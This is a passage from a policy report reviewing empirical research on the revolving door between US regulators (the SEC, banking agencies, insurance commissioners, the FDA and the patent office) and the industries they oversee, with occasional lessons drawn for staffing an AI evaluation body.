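An ordinary SEC lawyer may not be able to deliver a favour at all. Cox and Thomas (2019) point out in *Revolving Elites* that staff work closely together and that managers at several levels review their work. A lawyer who kept going easy on likely employers would have to get this past colleagues and managers. But the same review would also limit how tough one lawyer could be on her own. deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume lawyers can affect the outcome. If Cox and Thomas are right, some of the toughness may come from the cases rather than the lawyers, since specialist firms may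 recruit from the teams that handled the most serious cases.

Cox and Thomas worry more about the directors who run the SEC's main divisions. Directors have a large say in which kinds of misconduct the staff pursue and how the agency thinks about them, and they face much less review. Until the early 1980s, the SEC almost always promoted its division heads from its own staff. That practice ended in the late 1990s, and the agency has since recruited more and more of them from the private sector. In this report's terms, the top of the SEC went from fairly closed to porous. Cox and Thomas discuss possible reasons for the change, including a need for outside expertise and the growing politicisation of the agency. One of their remedies is to give each director hired from outside a deputy promoted from the staff.

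This is evidence of a weak point, but it falls well short of proving capture. Carpenter and Moss's test requires showing that directors from industry shifted policy and that the industry helped cause the shift. That is difficult because a director's most important favour to the industry might be that staff never think to look for a certain type of case. The director of an AI evaluation body would have similar influence when choosing which dangers to test for.

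POGO's main example also involves senior officials. In 2012 the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, wanted tighter rules to make money market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts, less vulnerable to runs. Former SEC employees lobbied against the plan, and a commissioner who had once worked for an investment firm was pivotal in stopping it. POGO presents this as an effect of the revolving door, but Cox and Thomas conclude that nobody can finally determine whether it was. The commissioner may simply have thought the plan was bad.

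Hiring leaders from industry also creates conflicts of interest that keep them out of some investigations, whatever their motives. Mary Jo White came to chair the SEC from a law firm that represented large financial institutions. In just under two years, she had to stand aside from more than four dozen enforcement investigations because of her former firm and clients or her husband's law firm. She returned to her old firm after leaving the SEC.

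### The jobs SEC lawyers don't take

Working for the defence is not the only way to earn good money from a knowledge of securities law. Plaintiffs' firms sue companies on behalf of investors, and their class actions recover roughly as much each year as the SEC does. The work calls for similar skills and has a similar purpose. At one leading plaintiffs' firm, revenue per lawyer compares very well with that of the top defence firms. Yet Platt, in *The Non-Revolving Door* (2021), found almost no movement between these firms and the SEC:

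- The ten leading plaintiffs' firms employed nobody with recent SEC experience to do this work.
- None of the SEC enforcement lawyers he identified from 2015 had left to do it.
- Of the enforcement division's upper and middle managers in January 2020, 85% had worked for defence firms and none for plaintiffs' firms.

Platt suggests two explanations. One is cultural capture, in which SEC lawyers may have come to share the defence bar's low opinion of investor class actions. The other is rent-seeking. If a former SEC lawyer's main asset is friends at the agency, defence firms will pay for those connections because their clients need favourable decisions from those friends. The connections are much less useful to a plaintiffs' firm, which has to persuade a judge.

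Platt also found that SEC lawyers do move in steady numbers to firms that represent whistleblowers. These firms act against companies, so the SEC lawyers they hire are very unlikely to share every view of the defence bar. But whistleblowers bring their information to the SEC, so knowledge of the agency and contacts there are valuable to these firms. This exception fits the second explanation better than the first, but it fits honest expertise in SEC procedure just as well.

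None of this shows that enforcement suffered. Many of the managers may have held the defence bar's views before they joined the SEC, and the lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' study who had come from law firms got the same results as the other lawyers. But Platt's findings give less reason to expect that good jobs outside the regulated industry will protect against capture, because SEC lawyers had such jobs available and didn't take them. An AI evaluator who could work for a university or an independent testing company might still see a job with a developer as the natural next step.

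### Senior officials across the federal government

Two larger databases show whether the SEC pattern holds elsewhere. Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies that issued fines between 2000 and 2022. Their paper gives the number of people as roughly 500 in one place and 1,338 in another. They pieced together careers from Senate hearings, official directories, LinkedIn and corporate biographies. About 69% of these officials had worked in the private sector before taking the top job, and 64% went there afterwards. On average, they had already spent 13 years in the private sector and 16 in government.

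Duchin and Wang matched each agency head to the agency's rules and to a database of more than half a million enforcement cases. After accounting for differences between agencies and between years, they found that agencies brought 53% more enforcement actions a year under revolving-door heads than under other heads, and that the total value of those actions was 486% higher. These results don't fit the simple view that people from industry go easy on it.

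Enforcement totals are also an imperfect measure of what each leader did. A large case can take years, so a new head may get credit for an investigation that a predecessor began, and a few very large settlements can make up most of a dollar total. Officials were also far more likely to enter government when their own party took the White House, so part of the difference between leaders may come from what a president wanted.

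The rules themselves are more concerning. Revolving-door heads were 45% to 60% more likely, depending on the measure, to oversee rules of above-average complexity. This fits the incentive to add complexity described by Zheng and by Brezis and Cariolle, but it could also be because people with industry experience know where simple rules would fail.

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the firms had at least one person in such a post who had worked for a federal executive agency. A firm appointed more former employees of an agency when that agency's rules for the firm became more restrictive, which fits the regulatory schooling hypothesis.

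The study also found that after a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. There was no such gain when the person had been out of government for longer, so the benefit seems to have come from current knowledge or contacts.

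Firms were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the appointment, which could mean the job was a reward. Emery and Faccio are cautious about this interpretation, because a firm might hire an official to help carry out a contract it has just won. The effect was also no stronger for the most powerful officials, who would have had the most to offer.

After these appointments, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract with the government, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. This happened mainly with simpler contracts, so unforeseen difficulties are unlikely to explain it. Contracting is very different from enforcement, but the SEC likewise collected smaller sums when its opponents employed many of its former lawyers. In both cases, the clearest cost came after people had left government, so a study of how strict they were in office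 would miss it.

### What the SEC missed at Madoff's firm

Platt notes that critics have blamed the revolving door for the SEC's failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who confessed in December 2008 to running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) describes what went wrong. Kotz was the SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and his office had searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people.

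Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff. One, from 2005, was titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" and listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never checked with an independent third party whether Madoff's trades had taken place. The inspector general's report found no evidence that senior officials had interfered with the staff's work, according to its abstract at NCJRS, a federal criminal justice library.

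The SEC's inspector general found that the teams that examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005 lacked skill. They were relatively inexperienced and planned poorly. Some consisted entirely of lawyers without much experience of trading in shares and options, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. One team looked for front-running (trading ahead of clients' orders) because, its supervisor explained, "that was the area of expertise for my crew". When the examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, they either dropped the matter or asked him to explain and accepted answers that were hardly plausible.

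The SEC's examinations of Madoff are a clear example of information dependence. In 1992, the staff wanted records from the central depository that holds US securities, but they got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, they drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. The inspector general's outside expert concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud. In another examination, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades told the SEC that it had no record of any for the period in question. The official who received this reply didn't follow it up or, according to the examiners, pass it on to them.

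An expert in options would have seen sooner that Madoff's returns were impossible. But the staff didn't need special knowledge of markets to ask a third party whether the trades existed, only an auditor's habit of not relying on the suspect's word. They also failed to share what they knew. At one point, two SEC offices were conducting almost identical examinations without knowing it, and one of the teams learned about the other's examination from Madoff.

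The SEC tried to fix both problems. Khuzami and Walsh, who led the enforcement and examination offices, described the changes in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2009). The enforcement office was setting up five specialised units and moving managers back to front-line investigations. A third of the examiners were training as certified fraud examiners, and a new course covered how to verify clients' assets with third parties. The SEC was still short of examiners. According to its *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009), it had just over 400 people to examine more than 11,000 investment advisers and 8,000 mutual funds.

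The SEC also sought more recruits from industry. It created posts for senior examiners with industry experience in areas such as trading and portfolio management, and a fellowship for seasoned financial experts. More than 380 people applied for the first six examiner posts. This was in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Khuzami and Walsh acknowledged that market conditions had made it a good time to recruit. An AI oversight body hiring in 2026 has to compete for staff with a booming industry.

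## What do the careers of banking supervisors show?

The SEC's luck with recruits in 2009 fits a wider pattern in American finance. People move into regulation when the industry is in trouble and leave when it is doing well.

Lucca and colleagues documented this for banking with CVs from a professional networking site. In 2013 they collected more than 35,000 profiles of people who had worked for a US banking regulator. The main regulators are the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Removing duplicates left 34,064 people. For comparison, they drew an equally large sample of people from the same employers who had never been regulators.

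Young people are more likely to post a CV and retired people rarely do, so the sample is smaller for earlier years. About 60% of the profiles came from the Fed. The search included staff of every kind, even interns, so "regulator" in this study means anyone who worked at a regulatory agency, whether or not they examined banks.

### Leaving in a boom

Outside recessions, about 3.5% of the sample left regulation for the private sector each year in the 1990s and about 3% in the 2000s. Roughly 3% a year moved from the private sector into regulation. In the data up to 2006, exits fell by about 1.35 percentage points around a recession, while entries rose by only 0.15 points. The economic cycle therefore affected these moves almost entirely through exits, much as Bond and Glode's model of a banking boom would predict.

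Entry into supervisory jobs mattered more after the financial crisis. *'Revolving Door' Between Fed and Banks Spins Faster* (Boesler and Kearns, 2015) reports that the Fed increased its supervisory staff by 46% between 2008 and 2013. Mark Imhof, an accountant, joined the New York Fed as an examiner in 2010. By 2015 he was a consultant helping companies with anti-money-laundering rules, which is the career path that the regulatory schooling hypothesis describes.

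People move into and out of banking regulation less often than the term "revolving door" suggests. Each year, moves in both directions totaled about 9% of the regulator sample, while about 20% of the comparison group changed jobs. The median stay in regulation was six years.

Stays have been getting shorter, though. About 88% of the people who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, against 64% of those who started two decades later. These percentages come from a straight line that Lucca and colleagues fitted through the cohorts, which drops by 1.2 points a year. The same method gives a fall from 65% to 49% for stays of more than five years. Adjusting for education and seniority reduces the three-year decline from 24 points to 18. CVs may also exaggerate the decline, because someone who spent a single year at the FDIC in 1988 could easily have dropped that job from a CV by 2013.

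Banking supervisors with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than their colleagues, even though Congress lets the banking agencies pay more than most of the government. Education is a crude measure of skill, but an AI oversight body would draw heavily on people with this kind of education and could expect the same difficulty keeping them.

### Flows against enforcement

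Lucca and colleagues then asked whether regulators leave for industry when their agency is strict. If industry employers reward leniency, fewer regulators should leave in strict periods. They measured strictness by counting the most severe formal orders each federal agency issued in each state and year, such as cease-and-desist orders and suspensions of deposit insurance. A bank that ignores one of these orders can end up in receivership.

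Lucca and colleagues estimate that seven more orders in a state in a year, which is one standard deviation, were associated with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the rate at which people entered regulation, from an average of 5.5%. The rate at which regulators left for industry also rose, by about 0.3 points from an average of 3.5%. The pattern held when they compared only states in the same year, so the national economy can't explain it. Both increases fit regulatory schooling, and the second is why they reject quid pro quo, their name for regulators trading leniency for jobs.

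But a count of exits can't show who left or what they had done. Suppose three of an agency's 100 examiners leave in a year with few enforcement orders, and five leave in a year with many, two of them for jobs at banks they had spared. The higher number of exits in the stricter year would count as evidence against the quid pro quo hypothesis, even though two examiners had done what it describes.

The measure of strictness also misses the easiest way to favour a bank. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. A bank rated 1 or 2 usually faces only informal action, which stays secret, while a rating of 3 or worse often obliges the agency to act formally. An examiner could therefore help a bank by rating it 2 instead of 3, and there would be no order to count. In earlier work that partly fills this gap, the same three economists and Sumit Agarwal found that more state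 regulators left for the private sector where regulators had given harsher ratings. But they were still comparing groups of officials, not the individual decisions of those who left.

The authors call their test "admittedly naïve", and *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), their post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, again cautions against treating it as conclusive. (Lucca worked at the New York Fed, one of the regulators in the sample.) The results make it unlikely that trading leniency for jobs drives most departures from banking agencies, though a minority of officials could still be doing it. The authors are more confident about retention, and they warn that tightening the one-year limit on joining a bank one has supervised could make it harder to keep good staff.

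### What happens at the bank that hires

If banks hire former regulators to reward favours, the hires should do little to improve the banks' risk management. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, followed executives who had worked for one of six US financial regulators between 2001 and 2015. Emery and Faccio cite the study's finding that 31% of 994 listed financial firms had at least one such former regulator on the board or in upper management.

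In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, the firm-specific part of its share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5% of its average. The firm also borrowed less relative to its size, partly because it paid smaller dividends. Chief risk officers and board-level risk committees were more common at firms that employed former regulators. Most of these effects were stronger for people from the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC, which monitor how much risk banks take, than for people from agencies that police markets, such as the SEC.

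Several comparisons support the link with regulatory experience. Risk did not fall when a firm hired an executive who had never been a regulator, or a former regulator whose old agency did not regulate the firm. It also did not fall when a chief executive gained regulatory experience by winning election to the board of a regional Fed bank.

A single executive could hardly change a bank much in three months, so the bank is probably often hiring her as part of a clean-up it had already decided on. Shive and Forster suggest that the bank's regulator may sometimes have asked for it. If the hire is part of a clean-up, the former regulator's skill is useful, but she personally caused only part of the fall in risk.

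They also looked for favours, but found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. Since they could see only public enforcement, they conclude that any quid pro quo "is not flagrant". The hiring firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement, which is consistent with investors expecting either better risk management or better access to the agency.

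### Insurance commissioners

The best evidence of leniency in financial supervision comes from insurance, where one identifiable person makes the decisions. Each US state regulates its own insurers under a commissioner. The commissioner must examine every insurer's finances at least once every five years but can order an exam sooner, and also picks the examiners and decides what the insurer must do afterwards. An exam lasts eight months on average, and the insurer pays for it. After about 30% of exams, the insurer must restate its accounts, which can damage its credit rating.

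Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, collected data on the careers of 271 insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. She found that 37% later worked in the insurance industry and 34% had come from it, but only 16% had done both. She compared commissioners who later joined the industry with those who did not, controlling for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all states in a given year.

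| Decision | Commissioners who later joined the industry |
|---|---|
| Number of exams per year | 9% fewer |
| Ordering an exam before it is due | 13.6% less likely |
| Making the insurer restate its accounts after an exam | 7% less likely, with a larger gap for big insurers |

These commissioners were also less likely than the others to order an early exam after an insurer's capital had fallen, and they did not make up for it with other penalties. This suggests that they did not conduct fewer exams because they were better at choosing whom to examine, since better targeting should have made them quick to act when an insurer got into difficulty.

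The larger gap for big insurers fits the rent-seeking hypothesis, because big insurers are the most likely to hire former commissioners. The evidence on timing fits less well. Shortly before leaving, these commissioners ordered more exams than before, though the exams were still less likely to end badly for the insurer. Tenekedjieva suggests that the commissioners were introducing themselves to future employers, while insurers wanted to finish an exam before a tougher successor arrived. That is possible, but nothing in the exam records confirms it.

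Commissioners who go into industry may be more lenient by temperament. To test this, Tenekedjieva used changes that twelve states made between 2000 and 2017 to their laws restricting what former officials can do. The changes covered all state employees, so the legislators were not reacting to a particular commissioner. After the laws became stricter, industry-bound commissioners held more exams and demanded more restatements. Their temperament would not have changed with the law, so the prospect of a job seems to have influenced them. However, twelve states is a small number, and few of the 271 commissioners can have been in office both before and after a change.

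The study's estimates of the harm are less certain. During the 2008 crisis, life insurers used their own models to overstate the value of their bonds. They did so more in states whose commissioners later joined the industry, by up to $6 billion in total, or 10% of reported capital. This comparison is based on about 40 states in one year. The estimate that consumers overpay by up to $27 billion a year is a rough extrapolation from the fall in an insurer's sales after a restatement.

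In 2008, the Arkansas insurance commissioner, Julie Benafield, decided a case in favour of United Healthcare. Nearly two years later, a judge threw out her orders because of "an appearance of impropriety"; by then she was working for the company. *Drinks, dinners, junkets and jobs* (Center for Public Integrity, 2016), which reported the case, also found that half of the 109 insurance commissioners who had left office in the previous decade had gone to work in the industry, and two had gone into consumer advocacy.

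Political ambition can also make insurance commissioners lenient. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, cites a 2007 study of car-insurance prices by Grace and Phillips, which found the most leniency among commissioners seeking higher political office. Those who went to the industry were only "mildly lenient". A rule against industry jobs would not prevent leniency caused by political ambition.

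### Why insurance looks different

Tenekedjieva thinks insurance commissioners probably differ from bank supervisors and SEC lawyers because states regulate insurance, and state regulators tend to be more lenient than federal ones. The commissioner's personal power seems at least as important. A bank examiner's findings and an SEC lawyer's work pass through layers of review, but a commissioner can decide not to order an exam without anyone's agreement. Cox and Thomas made the same point about the SEC's directors but lacked the kind of evidence that the insurance study supplies.

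The jobs that regulators leave for also differ. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*, a typical next job for a departing commissioner was a vice-presidency dealing with regulators. Good relations matter more in that job than a reputation for being hard to fool, whereas a law firm that defends clients in court wants proven litigators.

How much skill a porous system brings in also depends on who moves. King's College London's *Why revolving door in top financial sector jobs may not be quite so problematic* describes a study of the European Union's top financial regulators. Those who had moved repeatedly between the public and private sectors were less likely to be "doing finance" than to be working in law, government relations or public affairs. If mostly policy staff moved between AI developers and an evaluation body, the body would gain many ties to the industry but very little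 ability to test a model.

### Deference without a job offer

Studies of job moves can't detect officials who defer to a bank but plan to stay in their jobs. In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to investigate why its supervisors had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. Beim had a team of eight senior staff and could ask anyone anything, on condition that the findings stayed secret. The findings became public in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released them with hundreds of other documents.

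ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* describes Beim's 27-page report on the New York Fed. Beim found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers weakened findings as they sought consensus. Supervisors noticed risks accumulating before the crisis and gave long presentations about them, but the meetings ended without a decision about what to do. Some staff thought their colleagues showed "excessive deference" to banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark, but he refused.

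David Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire outspoken experts and assess staff partly on their willingness to contradict their managers. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience of bank compliance, looked like such a hire. The New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

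One series of recordings concerns a deal in which Goldman temporarily held some of Banco Santander's shares for a fee of about $40 million, which let Santander report a stronger capital position. Michael Silva, who led the Fed team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady". He wanted to press Goldman, but the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the Fed did not have. After a meeting with Goldman, another examiner worried that tough questions might discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. This examiner was treating a legal duty as a favour, since the law already required Goldman to give the Fed any information it asked for. An AI evaluator whose access depends on voluntary agreement would have more reason to worry that tough questions might discourage disclosure.

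Segarra concluded that Goldman did not have a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and her fellow compliance specialists agreed. Silva pointed to a section in Goldman's code of conduct and pressed her to change her finding. She refused, and he fired her a week later. Two outside experts told ProPublica that the code would not meet the Fed's standard.

The New York Fed says it dismissed her for poor performance and rejects the allegations about its supervision. Colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, and the recordings partly support them. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on who was right. On its own, the case shows officials disagreeing about one bank, in recordings that one of them chose to make. It is stronger evidence when read with Beim's report, because her manager advised her to be less definite and to seek consensus, habits that Beim had criticised.

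Segarra refused to give way, although she had come from the banks and had applied several times to work at Goldman. Silva had been at the New York Fed since 1992. Critics of the revolving door might expect their roles to be reversed.

Kwak offers an explanation for this kind of deference in his account of cultural capture. Besides the experiments on status, he cites research on social ties. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the platoons were assigned at random. Supermarket cashiers' pace depended on the cashiers who could see them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts. An examiner posted inside a bank works in view of the same bankers every day, so the New York Fed typically moves its examiners every few years.

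The industry also has more chances to form such ties. Kwak quotes the head of the US derivatives regulator, who said in 2011 that probably more than 90% of his agency's 475 recent meetings on new rules had been with large institutions or corporations. Kwak argues that officials rely on status and familiarity most when an issue is complex and their agency has little capacity to study it. If that is right, technical skill helps protect officials' independence, because an official who can check a claim has less need to trust the person making it.

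Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that social ties are hard to prove as the cause in any one case. Segarra's bosses may have deferred to Goldman, to their own lawyers or to each other, and the recordings contain some support for all three.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) published a review by Fed staff who had not supervised the bank directly. In the Federal Reserve Board's *Preface* (2023), they acknowledge that they wrote quickly and with hindsight. They put the first blame on the bank's managers and directors, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had done too little about the weaknesses they did find.

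Some of this was a failure of judgement. The bank's balance sheet tripled in two years and most of its deposits were uninsured, but supervisors rated its ability to fund itself as "strong", according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*. They also rated its governance as satisfactory from 2017 to 2021. The risk that bonds lose value when interest rates rise is among the most basic in banking, so a shortage of rare expertise can't be the main explanation.

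Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, three times the average. A new team had realised in late 2021 that the bank's risk management had not kept up with its growth, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review. The team discussed a possible downgrade with staff in Washington that November. The Federal Reserve Board's *Additional Topics* records that in January 2023, about two months before the bank failed, supervisors were planning to lower its rating for its exposure to interest rates.

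Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, attributed part of the delay to a change in policy. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, quotes his conclusion that this change had "impeded effective supervision". Supervisors had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr took office only in 2022, so he was largely criticising his predecessor's policy and had an interest in this explanation. But it fits what happened, since supervisors kept identifying problems and were slow to act on them.

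A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued instead that examiners already had considerable powers but paid too much attention to how banks were managed, much as management consultants would, and too little to the core financial risks. In his view, tougher supervision of the same kind would not have helped. The Fed's inspector general took a position between the two. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) recommended, among other things, guidance that would make supervisors assess both future risks and the relevant financial indicators.

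The failure therefore seems to have been mainly procedural, and a policy that discouraged early action made it worse. These causes can explain it even if no supervisor hoped for a job at the bank. Better-paid or more independent examiners might have written a sharper 32nd finding, but they would have faced the same slow process for turning a finding into a penalty. An AI oversight body could have the same problem if its testers found a dangerous capability but needed months to reach internal agreement before they could act.

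Since then, the banking agencies have lost many of the people who do this work. The American Prospect's *Another Biden Financial Regulator Spins Through the Revolving Door* (2025), an opinion piece from the Revolving Door Project, describes severe cuts at the OCC, the FDIC and the Fed. It also reports that Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, has joined a venture capital firm that backs cryptocurrency and financial technology companies. The piece doesn't measure how the cuts have affected supervision. The CV data are also a poor guide to those effects, because they cover a period when people mostly left because industry offered something better.

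## Do FDA reviewers and other evaluators favour companies that may hire them?

An AI evaluator who tests a model before its release works more like a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) than like a bank supervisor, who watches the same company for years. The FDA reviewer gets one product, a large file of test results that the company produced, and a deadline. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the new medicine in the United States.

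Many of these reviewers later work for drug companies. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, traced 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010, and published their count in *The BMJ* in 2016. According to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, 26 of them left the agency, and 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for the biopharmaceutical industry. Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* reports that 27 stayed in their roles and two held other FDA posts. The 15 who went to industry were more than half of those who left and about a quarter of the whole group.

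Mezher (2016) reports in *FDA and the Public Interest* that Bien and Prasad were "concerned by these findings". But their study counted job moves and did not examine any decisions. A reviewer who had scrutinised a company's application closely would look the same in their data as one who had approved it with little scrutiny, if both later took jobs in industry. They also started from a list of drugs that the FDA had approved, so they had no refusals to compare with the approvals. The Scientist's *Q&A* with Prasad notes that the analysis found no impropriety, but a count of job moves could not have detected any.

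Cancer reviewers may also get more job offers than their colleagues. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry is 45-fold greater*, found that job advertisements from the drug industry in medical journals were 45 times as common in blood and cancer medicine as in medical specialties generally. They later stressed that they had counted advertisements, not jobs. Even as a rough guide, the figure suggests that the 55 reviewers are a poor sample of the FDA. These reviewers may be a better match for AI evaluators, whose skills are also in heavy demand.

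### Reviewers who joined the companies they had reviewed

The reporter Charles Piller examined 28 FDA-approved drugs for an investigation in Science (2018). He found 16 medical examiners who had worked on them and then left for new jobs. Eleven of the 16 were working or consulting for companies they had recently regulated.

Moving to a company whose drugs the reviewer handled is more troubling than moving to the industry at large, but chance could explain many of these moves. A big drug company always has several products before the FDA, so a reviewer who goes into industry may well join a company whose drugs she has reviewed. To tell whether reviewing a company's drug makes a job there more likely, we would need to know how often reviewers joined companies they had never dealt with. The investigation also has the same gap as Bien and Prasad's study, because the FDA approved all 28 drugs.

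Piller's most detailed case concerns Thomas Laughren, who was the FDA's director of psychiatric products. In 2009 a panel of outside advisers considered whether AstraZeneca could market its antipsychotic Seroquel for more conditions. Wayne Ray, a health policy researcher, told the panel that his work linked the drug to sudden cardiac death in patients who also took certain other medicines. Laughren defended the company's trials, which had found no difference between the drug and a placebo. Ray answered that AstraZeneca had pooled the data from all its trials as if they came from one, a well-known statistical mistake. The panel voted overwhelmingly to recommend approval. In 2011 the FDA made the company add a warning about the cardiac risk. Soon afterwards Laughren left the agency and set up a consultancy that helped drug makers, including AstraZeneca, through the approval process.

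He apparently broke no rule. Nearly all the panel members also backed approval, so his judgement was not unusual, but they had heard his account of the evidence before they voted. He may have believed that account. The sequence of events is equally consistent with his thinking of a future client, defending his division's earlier work or being mistaken.

Joan Buenconsejo made a quicker move, joining AstraZeneca in 2014 after leading statistical analysis for FDA drug reviews in 2012 and 2013, including reviews of the company's products. By 2015 she had represented AstraZeneca before her former FDA colleagues. She told Science that she had strictly followed the FDA's recusal rules and saw no conflict of interest. RAPS (2018), the professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, reported that two FDA division directors had also left for drug companies in 2017. The director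 of one oncology division went to AstraZeneca in July, and the director of the metabolism division went to Sanofi in December.

Staff who leave the FDA can keep some influence over the agency. Doran Fink, who reviewed covid vaccines, left the FDA after about a decade for a job with the vaccine maker Moderna. For *Revolving door*, Doshi (2024) obtained the email in which the FDA's ethics staff explained Fink's restrictions. The law barred several kinds of lobbying contact, but the FDA told departing staff that they could help their new employers "behind the scenes".

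Piller also examined the outside doctors who vote on the FDA's advisory panels. Of 107 who had voted on the 28 drugs, 40 later received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drug's maker or a competitor, and seven received more than $1 million. Some of the largest sums funded studies at the doctors' universities and did not go to the doctors themselves. Jonathan Halperin, who received one of the larger totals, argued that a panel needs people with experience of the subject, and that such ties may come with that experience. The same argument would apply to an AI oversight body that brings in academics to judge a test, since many of them receive research money or computing power from developers.

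Genevieve Kanter, an economist who studies FDA advisory panels, found that advisers were more likely to vote for a drug if their only financial ties were to its maker than if they had ties to several companies. This may be because companies hire doctors who already think well of their drugs. But the pattern also fits the idea that experts who could work for many companies have less to lose by offending one of them.

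### Other reasons to approve a drug

FDA reviewers can be lenient even if they plan to stay at the agency until they retire. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the agency's review work, and the agency has committed to deadlines in return. A refusal sent on time also meets the deadline, but a reviewer in a hurry is more likely to miss a problem buried in the company's file, and missing a problem usually means approving the drug.

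Pressure for speed can also come from the agency's own leadership. Marty Makary, who resigned as FDA commissioner in 2026, had launched a pilot of very fast reviews called the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The agency quietly shelved it, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

Patients with a fatal illness and few treatments also press for approval, often with good reason. Industry funds some of this pressure. At meetings of the FDA's cancer-drug panel between 2009 and 2014, 31 of the 103 public speakers whom researchers could identify reported financial ties to companies seeking approval. Leaver's model of officials who avoid criticism also applies, because a company and patients protest at once when the FDA refuses a drug, while someone harmed by an approved drug may never learn the cause.

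These pressures apply to every company's drugs, or at least to every drug for a given disease, so they can't explain why a reviewer would favour one company over another whose product is equally good. Detecting that kind of favouritism requires many decisions by the same people, including some on companies that later hired them and some on companies that didn't.

### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

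The US Patent and Trademark Office has such records. Its examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that write and argue applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015 with the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners.

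The office sends applications to narrow technical groups and then distributes them within each group more or less at random, so an examiner can't pick the easy cases from a firm she would like to join. A supervisor must approve her decisions, but supervisors are busy and their own targets reward output, so the approval is mostly a formality. Every letter from the office includes the names of the examiner and the law firm.

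Tabakovic and Wollmann compared an examiner's decisions on applications from his future employer with his decisions on applications from other firms. They also adjusted for how well each firm did with other examiners. This rules out the simple explanations that some examiners are generous to everyone or that some firms file better applications. They then repeated the comparison for firms close to the one that hired him, assuming he would have considered working for those too.

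| | Firm that later hired the examiner | Other firms in the same ZIP code | Other firms elsewhere in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting a patent | 8.5 to 11.9 points higher | 4.2 to 7.5 points higher | 1.0 to 3.4 points higher |
| Later citations of each patent | 21% to 27% fewer | 6% to 8% fewer | 6% to 11% fewer |

The ranges come from different ways of adjusting for other factors. The average grant rate was 63%. Chance could explain the lowest figure for the rest of the city and the citation figures for the ZIP code, but the results for the hiring firm are less likely to be due to chance. Citations matter because later patents tend to cite inventions that proved useful. If an examiner applies a lower standard to a firm, more of its weak inventions should be patented, and those patents should attract fewer citations.

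The favour also affected how much each patent covered. Examiners normally make the applicant narrow the broadest claim by adding about 65 words of qualifications. They required 11 to 14 fewer words from firms that later hired them.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found two patterns which suggest that patent examiners favour law firms because they want jobs there, and not only because they already think well of the firms' work. Examiners granted patents at a higher rate to their future employers than to other firms, and the gap averaged 7.4 percentage points in years when private employers were adding few jobs and 16 in years of strong job growth. There is no reason for an examiner's honest opinion of a law firm to change with the national job market. Examiners who left also tended to get jobs near the colleges they had attended, and while still at the patent office they granted more patents to firms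 near those colleges. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference, so loyalty to the area is unlikely to explain it.

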